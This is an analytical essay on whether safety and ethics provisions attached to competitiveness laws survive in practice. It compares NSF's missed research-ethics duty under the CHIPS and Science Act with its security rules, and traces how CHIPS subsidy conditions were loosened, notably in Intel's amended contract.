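# What happens to safety provisions bundled into competitiveness legislation

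## How safety provisions enter competitiveness laws and how to judge their survival

Governments often write duties meant to reduce harm into laws whose main purpose is economic, such as building factories, funding research or keeping a lead in a technology. A bundled law is a law or order that pairs such safety provisions with goals of growth, industrial policy or technological leadership. Some of these provisions address the risks of AI systems, others research ethics, and others national security, for instance by keeping a foreign government away from sensitive work. Examples of bundled laws include the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the European Union's AI Act, and several presidential orders and state laws on AI.

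Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act to bring semiconductor manufacturing back to the United States and expand public research. The Act also gives the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research, an ethics duty and a set of security rules to carry out. Section 10343, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, gave NSF's director until August 2024 to make grant applicants address ethical and societal considerations where these apply. NSF's *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024), which seeks public comment on how the agency might do this, appeared in the Federal Register 18 days after the deadline. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) changes the agency's grant rules to put several of the Act's security sections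 into effect but contains nothing on section 10343. So far as those rules show, NSF has not carried out the ethics duty.

### Why legislators bundle

Legislatures have limited time, and leaders give priority to bills that many members need. A stand-alone bill on research ethics or AI risk can therefore face almost no opposition and still never reach a vote. Supporters of a safety duty can instead attach it to a large competitiveness bill, which is often the only suitable bill advancing that year. The bill's sponsors may accept the duty because each added clause may win over a member or an outside group, or at least remove someone's reason for voting no. This added support matters most in the US Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate and the majority party seldom has that many.

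The CHIPS and Science Act passed the Senate by 64 votes to 33, and its provisions seem chosen to build that majority. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *CHIPS and Science Act Summary* lists dozens of items, including 20 regional technology hubs, a programme for low-emissions steel, an advisory board on ocean acidification and support for federal work on trustworthy AI. But the roll call doesn't show which provisions won which votes, and it would be rash to assume that any senator backed the Act because of section 10343.

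In Europe, bundling also has a legal cause. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it, and it usually bases product rules on its power to harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely across the single market. The AI Act rests mainly on that power, so a European law on the risks of AI products was always going to be a law about the market for them too.

Legislators may also include a safety provision simply to collect credit and avoid blame. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a survey of economic theories of bureaucracy, lists this among the possible motives for handing a task to an agency, along with stopping the agency from drifting away from lawmakers' views and stopping a future legislature from changing the policy. A member who wants credit for acting on a risk has it on the day the law is signed, whether or not the duty ever binds anyone. If enough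 of the majority felt that way, a feeble result doesn't break the bargain, because they agreed to a feeble duty. The text of a law rarely settles whether its supporters wanted a binding duty or only the credit.

### Why the bargain comes apart

Even a sincere deal has a weakness because the two sides trade votes once but often receive what they were promised at different times.

In American budget law, an authorisation creates a programme and may name a sum for it, but doesn't provide the money. An appropriation provides the money, and Congress normally passes appropriations year by year. The CHIPS and Science Act appropriated money for semiconductors, but most of the rest was authorisation, as the Bipartisan Policy Center explains, so those programmes still needed appropriations. For example, the Act authorised $10 billion for regional technology hubs through fiscal year 2027, but the hubs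 couldn't spend any of that money until Congress appropriated it.

The Democrats lost the House of Representatives in elections three months after the Act became law. David Guston, a scholar of science policy, wrote in *Making the Most of the “Ethical and Societal Considerations”* (2023) that the Act's research ambitions shrank almost immediately in the spending bill that followed. In Issues in Science and Technology's *CHIPS and Science Opens a Door for Society*, a year after the Act became law, a member of Congress who had helped to pass it was still calling for the political will to fund its science half.

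McCubbins, Noll and colleagues (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, treated an agency's structure and procedures as an agreement that legislators and the president make in advance. Each of them will later have a reason to press the agency for something the coalition never agreed to, so they all gain by limiting their own influence from the start. Procedure is one way to do this. As Shapiro summarises the argument in *The Revenge of the Enacting Coalition*, Congress requires agencies to follow set steps before they decide, and picks steps that make the outcome it wanted more likely.

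Correcting an agency after it strays is hard, as McCubbins and his co-authors illustrated with air pollution control. Suppose one group of legislators wants a subsidy, another wants a strict safety duty, and neither has a majority alone, so they pass both together. The agency then pays out the subsidy but applies the duty loosely. To repair the duty, the second group needs a new law, which again requires the first group's votes. But the first group already has its subsidy and may well prefer the duty loose, in which case the new law fails. The second group would be in a better position if the subsidy also needed a new vote every year, because it could then withhold its support.

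Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle, in a reply to that article, pointed to a second danger. Even if an agency is faithful to the deal, later coalitions may change its direction, so the coalition that enacts the deal has to protect it from them too. MacDonald and McGrath (2019), in *A Race for the Regs*, call an agency's departure from the deal "bureaucratic drift" and its undoing by later lawmakers "coalitional drift". Guarding against one can expose a law to the other. When one party holds both Congress and the presidency, it can safely give a friendly agency wide discretion, but the next administration inherits that discretion. MacDonald and McGrath suggest statutory deadlines to limit both risks, since a deadline can push the agency to write its rules while its political allies are still in office.

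Gersen finds only mixed evidence for the popular assumption that agencies always want more power, and gives examples of agencies that refused it. The Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no authority over greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco. An agency may prefer to stay out of a field that will bring controversy or conflict with other agencies. Under competitiveness laws, agencies seem more likely to avoid authority over safety than to seek too much of it, because the agency in charge often has another main job, such as awarding grants or subsidies, and the safety duty can only complicate that job.

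Glen Robinson, another commentator in the 1989 exchange, objected that the model was too general to show how lawmakers could use structure and process to favour a particular policy. The theory gives good reasons to expect safety provisions to decay, but it is much less useful for predicting which clauses will last.

### From vote to enforcement

Once an American provision is enacted, and funded if it needs money, it usually passes to an agency. The drafting determines how much the provision then depends on that agency. A self-executing duty binds on a date set in the law and needs no further rule, standard or budget. A delegated duty takes effect only after an agency or standards body writes the details. Clauses often combine the two. For example, the American Security Drone Act of 2023 bars the use of NSF funds to buy certain foreign drones from 22 December 2025. The ban takes effect without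 any action by NSF, but the Secretary of Homeland Security determines some of the manufacturers it covers.

A delegated duty can stall at several points even when no one repeals or amends the law, as one provision of the CHIPS and Science Act shows. It called for consistent policies against sexual harassment across federal research agencies, based on guidelines from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). OSTP issued the guidelines in January 2025. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed 17 research agencies that year and found, about three months before an October deadline, that none had policies that fully matched the guidelines. OSTP was supposed to monitor the agencies' progress, but as of July it had not hired anyone to lead that work.

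Enforcement comes last, and it depends on who owes the duty. If a company owes it, a regulator needs the staff and legal power to investigate and punish violations. If an agency owes it, someone has to hold the agency to it. Congress can call hearings or restrict the agency's budget, and GAO can publish a critical report. Federal courts can order an agency to do something it has unlawfully failed to do, but only if the law requires that specific action and the person suing can show a personal injury. Few people could show such an injury if, for example, an agency left a required question off a grant form.

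The process is different in the EU, where the executive, the European Commission, drafts the proposal. The European Parliament and the Council of member-state ministers each adopt a position on it. The three institutions then negotiate the text in a closed meeting called a trilogue, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result. Outsiders can compare the final law with the Commission's proposal and the two opening positions, all of which are public, but they can't see the trading. Accounts of who gave up what come largely from leaks and participants.

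An EU law normally enters into force within weeks of publication, but its duties may apply only months or years later, on dates set in the text. For product rules, this interval allows time to write technical standards. The law states requirements in broad terms, and the Commission asks European standards bodies to work out the technical detail. Following a standard is voluntary, but companies that follow one the Commission has accepted are legally presumed to comply. The duty legally applies on its date even if the standards aren't ready, but in practice it can work much like a delegated duty, because companies facing a deadline with no standard will press for more time. Moving the date requires an amending law, which must itself be proposed and negotiated. National authorities do most of the enforcement.

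A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress. The order directs federal agencies to act within powers and budgets that Congress has already given them, so it can appear in weeks, but it can't appropriate money and the next president can revoke it. NSF (2024) added a section on environmental justice to its grant manual to carry out an order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The same edition of the manual added rules on foreign talent recruitment based on the CHIPS and Science Act, and those stayed in effect. Some effects of an order can outlast it, for instance when an agency has issued a formal regulation that later administrations must go through a full procedure to withdraw.

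Orders can also delay the documents agencies use to carry out statutes. In December 2025, NSF postponed a new edition of its grant manual because an order on federal grantmaking required the White House budget office to revise the government-wide rules first. A draft replacement was open for comment in July 2026, according to *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026).

### Five tests of survival

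A provision can fail at any of these stages, and describing it only as "passed" or "gutted" leaves out most of them. Five questions distinguish the outcomes.

1. Did the provision keep its proposed strength at enactment? Dilution means a loss of strength in scope, duties, penalties or timing, measured against an earlier text. The earlier text needs naming, since a clause that comes out of a trilogue may be weaker than Parliament's version and stronger than the Commission's.

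2. Was it funded? A research programme cannot start without an appropriation. Rewriting a form takes only staff time, so the lack of a budget line is a poor excuse there. Duties on companies cost the government little until someone has to enforce them.

3. Did the responsible body issue what the provision needed to work? That may be a rule, a standard, a set of guidelines or a revised form. A request for public comment doesn't count, however useful it may be as a first step.

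4. Did it apply on the original date? The length of a delay matters, and so does the reason. According to NSF's *Important Notice No. 149*, a set of questions and answers on its security rules, several requirements slipped from 10 October to 2 December 2025 because the government had shut down for want of appropriations. The rules then took effect, with a grace period to the end of the year for applicants still using old forms. A delay of seven weeks under a shutdown says little about support for a rule. A delay that lawmakers enact because the regulated companies asked for it says rather more.

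5. Is it still in force and enforced? A clause can sit in the statute book for years with nobody checking compliance. Evidence of enforcement includes inspections, fines, refused applications and cancelled grants, though a shortage of penalties may also mean that people are obeying.

The answers cannot be added up into a score, because a clause that lost half its scope in negotiation but applied on time may prevent more harm than a strict one delayed until its standards are ready.

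A changed provision is not always a worse one. Lawmakers sometimes narrow a definition because the first draft caught harmless products, or postpone a duty that nobody yet knows how to meet. A theoretical paper given at Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy* observes that a fixed statute can have different consequences as the world changes, and argues that delegating to agencies with some autonomy helps government adapt. Self-executing duties are therefore not always preferable, because an agency with enough discretion to neglect a provision can also keep it up to date. Whether a particular change did damage depends on whether the new text still covers the harm the provision was meant to prevent.

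## Ethics and security duties in the CHIPS and Science Act

The CHIPS and Science Act gave NSF its ethics duty and its security duties on the same day. NSF implements both through its Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide, a manual that grant applicants must follow. Because the agency, budget and manual are the same for both, they can't explain why one set of duties took effect and the other didn't.

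### What section 10343 requires

The section opens with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force, that the risks of emerging research may be apparent as early as the basic research stage and that considering them during design and review may prevent harm. The binding provision that follows, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires NSF's director to revise proposal instructions within 24 months of 9 August 2022 so that proposals cover ethical and societal considerations "where such considerations are applicable".

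The Act sets a deadline for revising the instructions and allows no exception, but almost everything after that depends on someone's judgement. Congress set no test for what counts as "applicable", so NSF could define the word narrowly or leave each applicant to decide. The director must evaluate the considerations when reviewing a proposal, but they count towards the award only "as deemed necessary by the Director". A director who never deemed this necessary would arguably still be complying with the Act.

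Applicants have even more discretion. The section lists things they "may include, as appropriate", such as foreseeable risks to society, ways to reduce those risks, and partnerships that could help. Instead of describing any risk, an applicant may assert that no readily foreseeable implications are apparent. A team proposing a new method for designing proteins could lawfully write two pages on misuse and safeguards, or one sentence saying it foresees no problem. The one-sentence answer is the easiest for a busy applicant, though it still puts the team on record and a reviewer can dispute it.

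The rest of the section requires the director to consult outsiders and write clear guidance on what counts as a "readily foreseeable or quantifiable risk", and to fund research on the ethical and societal implications of NSF-supported science. The director must also encourage grant holders to update their thinking about risks in their annual reports, though grant holders don't have to do so.

All of this makes section 10343 a delegated duty. No applicant owes anything under it until NSF rewrites the instructions.

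### How the deadline passed

NSF had a convenient chance to do this on time when it issued a new edition of the manual in January 2024, to take effect on 20 May, less than three months before the ethics deadline. NSF used that edition to carry out several other duties from the Act, but the edition's summary of changes contains nothing on section 10343.

NSF missed the 9 August 2024 deadline for its instructions to applicants and requested public comments on 27 August. In an accompanying letter, it asked the public seven questions, some of them very broad, such as which technologies could cause significant harm in the foreseeable future. The sixth was how ethical considerations could fit into the instructions and into merit review, NSF's process for judging proposals, and what difficulties this might cause. NSF planned to use the answers, at its discretion, to inform future programmes and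 funding, but it gave no date for the instructions.

In a second notice, NSF (2024) extended the comment period to 13 December 2024. *NSF Seeks Feedback on Draft Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (Seger, 2024) reported that NSF released a draft of the next edition of its manual on 12 December. The agency therefore wrote the draft before it had all the comments on ethics. It could still have added an ethics instruction afterwards, but that edition never came out. In December 2025, NSF deferred it to wait for new government-wide grant rules and issued a supplement to the old manual instead.

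The deferral is a poor excuse for the missing instruction. In the supplement, NSF promised to keep issuing policy notices in the meantime, including to "implement statutes". The supplement also made 16 changes, even revising the wording on how to return money to the agency without a paper check, but none of them concerns section 10343.

In June 2026, NSF (2026) announced a draft Guidance on Financial Assistance that would replace the manual. According to an NSF presentation (2026), the agency started from the December 2024 draft, which it had released before the comment period on ethics closed.

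Four published reviews of the new draft suggest that it doesn't carry out section 10343 either, since none of them mentions a new ethics statement for applicants. The most thorough, the UC Office of the President's *University of California System Comments on Draft NSF Guidance on Financial Assistance* (2026), is a 16-page letter that compares the draft with the current manual. The Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents 69 leading research universities, also sent a detailed letter, enclosed in Northwestern University's *Comments on U.S. National Science Foundation Proposal/Award Information* (2026). The trade publication R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds* describes changes in about ten of the draft's 26 guides, and Cobb summarised the main changes for biologists.

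This isn't proof, since both university letters warn that they don't cover every change. Still, universities would probably notice a new element in the roughly 43,000 proposals NSF receives each year. The University of California objected to far smaller things, including a missing cross-reference in the budget instructions. NSF plans one more 30-day comment period and hopes to issue the Guidance in early to mid fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. An ethics instruction in the final version would arrive more than two years late.

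### The security rules in the same manual

The closest counterpart to the ethics duty is section 10632, on foreign talent recruitment programmes, through which foreign governments recruit scientists who work elsewhere. The Act treats some of these programmes as "malign". Congress gave research agencies 24 months to adopt a policy on them, the same time it gave NSF for the ethics duty. Under the U.S. Code, the policy must require every researcher named in a proposal to certify that they don't belong to a malign programme, and to do so again every year of the award. The university must certify that its researchers know of the rule and have complied. NSF added the rule to its manual on 20 May 2024, 81 days before the deadline.

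The same edition introduced the rule on foreign money in section 10339B. Universities with NSF grants must report each year any support of $50,000 or more from sources associated with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The first reports were due on 31 July 2024, with one extension to 3 September, according to COGR, an association of research institutions that tracks federal grant rules. Universities were therefore completing their first security reports when NSF missed its ethics deadline.

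Other security rules took much longer. Section 10339A bars NSF from funding a university that has a contract with a Confucius Institute, a language and culture centre backed by the Chinese government, unless NSF's director grants a waiver. *Research Security in Focus* (Barber, 2025), a progress report from NSF's research-security office, still listed this rule and security training as "in progress" in June 2025, nearly three years after the Act became law. Both took effect on 2 December 2025, and NSF (2025) exempted proposals submitted before that date.

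| Duty in the Act | What it requires | Entered NSF's manual |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign talent programmes (section 10632) | Researchers certify that they don't belong to a malign programme; universities certify that those researchers know of the rule and have made their certifications | 20 May 2024 |
| Foreign money (section 10339B) | Universities report support of $50,000 or more each year | 20 May 2024 |
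| Development plans (section 10313) | Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers with substantial NSF support have a career plan, updated yearly | 20 May 2024 |
| Confucius Institutes (section 10339A) | Universities certify that they have no contract with one, or obtain a waiver | 8 December 2025 |
| Security training (section 10634) | Researchers complete a course within the 12 months before applying | 8 December 2025 |
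| Research ethics (section 10343) | Applicants address ethical and societal considerations where applicable | No entry by December 2025 |

The security rules also have gaps. The Act calls for a yearly certification from every researcher covered by the talent rule, but as of November 2025 NSF collected it only from project leaders and planned to add the rest "at a future date".

In other respects, NSF is going further than Congress required. AAU objected that the draft Guidance replaces the Act's definition of a malign talent programme with a broader summary. It also objected that universities would have to certify that their researchers are not in such programmes, which a university may have no way of knowing. The UC Office of the President noted that NSF intends to ban NSF-funded collaboration with organisations on various government restriction lists, and with their employees, once the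 Guidance takes effect.

### Why NSF acted on security first

The wording of the two duties partly explains why NSF handled them differently. Belonging to a talent programme is a yes-or-no matter and Congress supplied the definition, so NSF mainly had to add a certification to its forms. The ethics duty required NSF to work out what counts as a foreseeable risk in fields as different as astronomy and synthetic biology, and to consult the public on it. Congress also limited public comment on the talent policy to 60 days but set no limit for ethics, where the comment period ran for 108 days.

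However, the vague wording also made the duty easier to satisfy, so it doesn't explain why NSF took two years to begin consulting. After a short consultation, NSF could have lawfully met the deadline with one paragraph telling applicants to discuss ethical and societal considerations where they apply. Such guidance might be weak, but NSF could have improved it later.

Penalties explain less about the delays than one might expect. Under the security rules, a member of a malign programme can't hold a senior role on an NSF grant. A university that withholds records about foreign money may have its award reduced, suspended or terminated, under the provision reproduced in FindLaw's *Foreign financial support* (2024). The ethics section has no similar penalties. But the security penalties fall on researchers and universities, and it was NSF that missed the ethics deadline. Neither the ethics section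 nor the talent section penalises the agency for being late. The Confucius Institute rule, which can cost a university all its NSF funding, was also among the slowest to arrive.

Finding qualified reviewers is a more serious difficulty. NSF's staff can process a certification, but someone has to read and judge an ethics statement. In a summary of its response to NSF, the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB) pointed out that NSF chooses review panels for their knowledge of a scientific field, so they may lack the expertise to assess ethical or security concerns. FASEB wanted a uniform process outside merit review. In its comments, FASEB (2024) also suggested expanding the existing training in responsible conduct of research.

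FASEB's concern about the panels was reasonable, but the Act already allows for it. Congress made the director responsible for evaluating the ethical considerations and required only that the director take account of "any relevant input" from reviewers. A separate process of the kind FASEB proposed therefore seems compatible with section 10343. Training alone would not satisfy the section, because the Act requires the considerations to appear in the proposal. NSF has expanded the training, but the additions concern security. Universities must now certify that their courses on responsible research cover security threats and export controls, and the draft Guidance has similar requirements.

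The burden of an ethics statement on applicants looks small compared with the work of preparing a proposal. NSF estimates that a proposal takes 120 hours to prepare, or 5.16 million hours a year across all applicants. If an ethics statement took two hours on average, it would add 86,000 hours, an increase of less than 2%. NSF imposed the security rules even though they also take up applicants' time. The University of California's letter describes the work of checking foreign contracts, collecting certifications and correcting errors.

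The burden on reviewers may now matter more. NSF's December 2025 supplement allows a proposal to go ahead with two reviews, one of them by NSF staff, which leaves fewer outsiders to notice a risk. The National Science Board (2025), which oversees NSF, has also recommended renaming one of the agency's two review criteria from "Broader Impacts" to "Societal Benefits". Ethics questions fit most naturally under Broader Impacts, and the new name may make reviewers less inclined to think about harm.

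Political support is the hardest explanation to test, but the dates provide some evidence. NSF missed the ethics deadline under President Biden, who had signed the Act, so the change of administration in January 2025 can't explain the missed deadline, though it may explain why nothing followed. The new administration issued several orders on federal research, and NSF wrote them into its draft Guidance. One led to a rule against funding "dangerous gain of function" research, meaning experiments that make infectious agents or toxins more dangerous. The rule is much narrower than section 10343, and R&D World reports that it excludes work done only on computers. Still, the rule shows that NSF will put restrictions on harmful research into its manual when the White House wants them.

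Congress and both administrations backed the security duties. A presidential memorandum from the end of Trump's first term had already called for stronger research security, and the Biden administration wrote the guidance for carrying it out. NSF also has a research-security office, which publishes a list of what it has finished and what remains. By contrast, ten heads of NSF directorates and offices issued the ethics request, which may mean that the whole agency supported it or that no one in particular was responsible for it. AAU's summary of the Act listed section 10343 among the research-security provisions, reasonably, since the section also covers security risks. But NSF's security office didn't include it in the progress list of June 2025.

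The development plans for students and postdoctoral researchers show that NSF wasn't concerned only with security. The plans have nothing to do with national security, yet NSF put them into the manual in May 2024, in the same edition as the first security rules. Like the talent rule, they involved a definite task that NSF could add to an existing process. Six duties at one agency are too few to separate the causes, but an open-ended task with no clear owner explains the facts better than hostility to ethics does.

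### Half the authorised budget

Lack of money is another possible explanation, since Congress funded science far below the levels the Act authorised. The Act authorised $17.8 billion for NSF for fiscal year 2026. Congress provided $8.75 billion, or 49% of that, in a law signed on 23 January 2026, according to *NSF's Quiet Revolution*, an article by Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing tools.

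| Fiscal year | Authorised ($ billion) | Enacted ($ billion) | Shortfall ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.90 | 9.87 | 2.03 |
| 2024 | 15.65 | 9.06 | 6.59 |
| 2025 | 16.71 | 9.06 | 7.65 |
| 2026 | 17.83 | 8.75 | 9.08 |

Over the four years, NSF received about $25 billion less than the Act authorised. The gap grew because the authorised sums rose every year while actual funding fell after 2023. By 2026 NSF had slightly less than the $8.84 billion it received in fiscal 2022, the year the Act passed, even before adjusting for inflation. But Congress was also protecting the agency, since the White House had asked for only $3.9 billion.

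The funding shortfall doesn't explain the missing ethics instruction, because NSF wrote the security rules under the same budgets. A staff shortage could have forced NSF to choose between the two, but that wouldn't explain why it chose security.

Money matters more for the other half of section 10343, which requires NSF to fund research on the ethical and societal implications of its work. NSF's 2024 request for comments pointed to two existing programmes in this area: Ethical and Responsible Research, and Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT). NSF didn't say it was using either to meet the research duty, though their grants could well qualify. Congress named no sum and set no minimum, so a handful of awards might be enough to comply, and NSF could shrink both programmes a great deal without clearly breaking the Act.

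Such programmes also cannot replace the instruction that NSF never wrote. ReDDDoT is for researchers who already want to work on responsible technology. Under the instruction, NSF would have asked applicants in every field it covered what their work might do, including those who had never considered it.

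## Conditions attached to the CHIPS subsidies

The Act that gave NSF its ethics duty also paid companies to build semiconductor factories, and companies that took the money had to accept requirements called award conditions. These conditions concern national security, labour and accountability for public funds, and none of them is an AI safety rule. They are still useful evidence because a single contract can combine conditions that Congress wrote with others that officials added. Intel has published its contract and the amendment that loosened it.

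### How an award works

Congress created the subsidy programme in a defence law of January 2021 and appropriated $39 billion for it in the 2022 Act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, runs the programme. By July 2026 Commerce had awarded 24 companies about $31.7 billion in direct funding for 49 projects, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). The companies pay most of the cost themselves. An earlier audit, GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025), found that the median award covered 14.2% of a project's expected capital spending.

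A company usually builds before it receives the money. Its contract divides each project into milestones, such as constructing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. Commerce pays part of the award when the company proves it has reached a milestone.

Each milestone has an anticipated completion date and a due date. A company faces no penalty for missing the anticipated date, but if it misses the due date, it loses the payment for that milestone. The whole project also has a clawback date, and if the company hasn't finished by then, Commerce may demand back money it has already paid. By April 2026, companies other than Intel had completed 24 milestones without missing a due date, though nine unfinished milestones had passed their anticipated dates.

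### Where the conditions come from

The strongest conditions are in the statute, 15 U.S.C. 4652 (*Semiconductor incentives*). Commerce must set target dates for starting and completing each project, and must recover up to the full award if the company misses them. It can waive recovery only if the company couldn't have foreseen or controlled the cause of the delay, and it must notify Congress. Applicants must commit to investing in workers and the community, including through training and education benefits. The statute also applies federal prevailing-wage rules to construction and bars companies from spending the money on facilities abroad. Section 102(g) of the 2022 Act bars them from using award money for share buybacks or dividends, as a letter from the Office of Senator Baldwin notes.

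Two further statutory conditions, known as guardrails, concern foreign rivals. For ten years after an award, the company may not materially expand chip manufacturing in China or another "foreign country of concern", with exceptions for older kinds of chip. It also may not knowingly engage in joint research or technology licensing with a "foreign entity of concern", such as a company that the Chinese government controls, if the technology raises national-security concerns. The second ban lasts for "the applicable term" of the award, which Congress didn't define. A company that breaks either ban can lose its whole award.

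The Department of Commerce filled in the details in a regulation, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). It had proposed a version in March 2023 and received 27 submissions, many from the industry. In response, it exempted work on technical standards, customer support and research within a corporate group from the joint-research ban. It refused to exempt work between equipment makers and their suppliers because it thought this work could help foreign militaries produce advanced chips.

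The proposed rule had also defined the term of both the expansion ban and the joint-research ban as ten years. Some commenters questioned whether Commerce had the power to do this, since Congress had specified ten years only for the expansion ban. Commerce dropped the definition and left the length of the joint-research ban to each contract. This was weaker than the proposed rule, although the commenters' reading of the statute was fair. In December 2023 Commerce tightened the rule's wording to make clear that building a new factory counts as expansion.

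Other conditions came from the funding notice, which Commerce issued in February 2023 to invite applications. It required companies seeking more than $150 million to plan childcare for their factory and construction workers, as reported in Fox Business' *Biden admin tells companies seeking CHIPS funding to avoid stock buybacks*. The statute contains no childcare requirement. Applicants also had to disclose their plans for stock buybacks.

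Officials negotiated the remaining conditions company by company. In July 2025, 27 of the 40 projects had profit-sharing agreements, under which the company would pay the government part of any profits above a set threshold. The Commerce Department wanted these mainly to discourage applicants from understating their expected profits to get a larger award. NIST also negotiated limits on shareholder payments that went beyond the statutory ban on using award money for such payments.

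### Intel's amended contract

Under a contract signed in November 2024, Intel was to receive up to $7.865 billion, the largest direct funding award in the programme, for six projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. In August 2025 Commerce agreed to pay the remaining $5.695 billion at once in return for shares. GAO put the government's stake at 9.9% of the company, worth $8.9 billion at the time.

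The two sides also agreed to release Intel from its obligations "to the maximum extent permissible under Applicable Law". The contract is an unusually good test of what a statute protects, because the parties set out to remove every obligation the law allowed them to. The table compares the statutory conditions with the changes in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the US securities regulator that includes the amendment.

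| Condition | In the statute? | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and production milestones | Only target dates for starting and completing a project | Removed; "completion" now means spending a set sum |
| Profit sharing | No | Removed |
| Workforce policies beyond the legal minimum | No | Removed |
| Commitments to invest in workers and the community | Yes | Kept |
| Prevailing wages for construction workers | Yes | Removed from the contract, but the statute still applies |
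| No award money for buybacks or dividends | Yes, in section 102(g) of the 2022 Act | Kept |
| No change of control involving prohibited persons or foreign entities of concern | Not directly; the statute bars awards to foreign entities of concern | Kept |
| No major expansion in countries of concern | Yes, for ten years | Kept |
| No sensitive joint research with foreign entities of concern | Yes, for an undefined term | Kept, but it may have expired |
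| No award money for facilities abroad | Yes | Kept |

The conditions that lasted were mostly statutory. The drafters seem to have checked the amendment closely against the law. For instance, they let Intel move money between its projects, but no project could receive more than $3 billion, the most the statute allows without a special presidential certification.

Politics could also explain why the security conditions survived, since both parties wanted to keep advanced chipmaking out of China. The labour conditions are a better test of whether the statute mattered. Commerce removed Intel's workforce policies wherever the law allowed, but it kept a clause that puts Intel in default if it breaks the worker commitments the statute requires. The statute therefore seems to have protected a condition that officials had little wish to keep. This protection was limited, because Congress left most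 of the content of those commitments to Intel and Commerce. The amendment also lets Intel spend its $65 million workforce award on its factories instead.

The change-of-control clause is a partial exception. The statute has no such clause, but it does bar Commerce from giving an award to a foreign entity of concern, and the contract stops a company from becoming one after it has the money. Other takeover terms had no statutory counterpart, and Commerce gave them up. For example, under Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024), a takeover could qualify for a safe harbour only if, among other things, the company kept investing at least $5 billion a year in semiconductor research in the United States.

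### Statutory conditions that lost their force

Some of the conditions that survived may now have little effect. Intel's contract still includes the clawback for unfinished projects, as the statute requires, but the amendment changed the definition of completion. Under the original contract, a project was complete when Intel had met the required milestones to Commerce's satisfaction. Now all six projects are complete once Intel has spent a total of $7.865 billion on eligible costs, the same amount as its award. The amendment also moved the start date for eligible costs from February 2024 back to February 2023, so another year of past spending counted.

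Intel certified that it had already spent the money, and Commerce treated all six projects as complete on the day it amended the award. If Intel never finished its Ohio factory, Commerce could not use this clause to get the money back. Commerce also no longer requires Intel to report progress on the old milestones.

Congress tried to make the clawback hard to avoid by limiting waivers to delays outside the company's control. But it didn't define "complete", and Commerce avoided the need for a waiver by redefining the word in the contract. A half-built factory is arguably not a completed project in any ordinary sense, but someone would have to make that argument, and Commerce, which is responsible for enforcing the clawback, has already accepted the opposite view.

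The joint-research ban may have a similar problem. Commerce left the ban's length to the contracts, and Intel's contract ended it on the last day of the "Period of Performance". The amendment redefined that period to end when the projects are complete. On a literal reading, the ban therefore expired in August 2025. The clauses on worker commitments and on becoming a foreign entity of concern apply during the same period, so they may have expired too.

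This reading may be wrong. Intel told investors that the joint-research restrictions would continue to apply and that a breach could mean repaying some or all of the award. The parties would have had little reason to preserve clauses that ended the same day, so the overlap may be a drafting mistake. A company that wanted to avoid repayment could still rely on the literal wording.

The ban on expansion abroad has no such weakness. The statute sets the ten-year term and Intel's contract repeats it, so the ban should last until November 2034. The contract also specifies what counts as expansion, including building any new plant and adding production space that raises an existing plant's capacity by more than 5%. Intel must notify Commerce before a planned expansion in a country of concern, even if it believes an exception applies. If Commerce objects, Intel has 45 days to show that it has abandoned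 the plan.

Even this ban depends on Commerce's willingness to enforce it. The statute allows Commerce to accept measures that reduce the security risk instead of recovering the money. It also exempts Commerce's decisions on expansion from the usual federal rulemaking procedures and the usual form of court review. Commerce now owns a stake in Intel, worth about $44.6 billion in July 2026, which may give it a financial reason to be lenient with the company.

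### Childcare and other changes

Companies other than Intel also got new terms. GAO found that Commerce had amended awards for 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026. Nine of them agreed to changes in their workforce activities. The changes included removing childcare requirements, giving companies more freedom in how they spent workforce money, and adding detail on when to submit progress reports. GAO doesn't report how many companies had their childcare requirements removed.

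Like an executive order, the childcare requirement was quick to create and easy to remove, because it rested on a funding notice and individual contracts. To remove it, Commerce needed the agreement of the companies, which had good reason to give it, but not a vote in Congress or a new regulation.

Two other companies changed their milestone schedules in ways that look like ordinary project management. One delayed two projects, along with their clawback dates, by two years so that it could add a third project elsewhere and open it sooner. The other moved only its anticipated dates and still has to finish by the original deadline. For Intel, by contrast, Commerce removed the outstanding milestones altogether.

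Intel's case matters a great deal to the programme because Intel had received $7.865 billion, or 60%, of the $13.1 billion that Commerce had paid out by April 2026. In most of the newer awards, Commerce has also taken shares in the recipient, which it didn't do when it first made the earlier awards.

### The cancelled research awards

The 2022 Act also appropriated $11 billion for semiconductor research. By July 2026 Commerce had cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of that, according to GAO. Most of the money was for the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research partnership between government and industry that Congress had required Commerce to establish. The center is an industrial programme, not a safety provision, but its case shows that being written into statute and funded does not necessarily make a provision secure.

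Commerce had awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a new nonprofit, to run the center. Natcast signed up 200 companies and universities as members and chose an operator for a laboratory to study extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of printing very small circuits. In August 2025 Commerce cancelled the award. Natcast dismissed all its staff and closed the next month. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid, but $64.1 million went to closing costs such as leases. GAO estimated that at least two years of planning time were lost because of the change.

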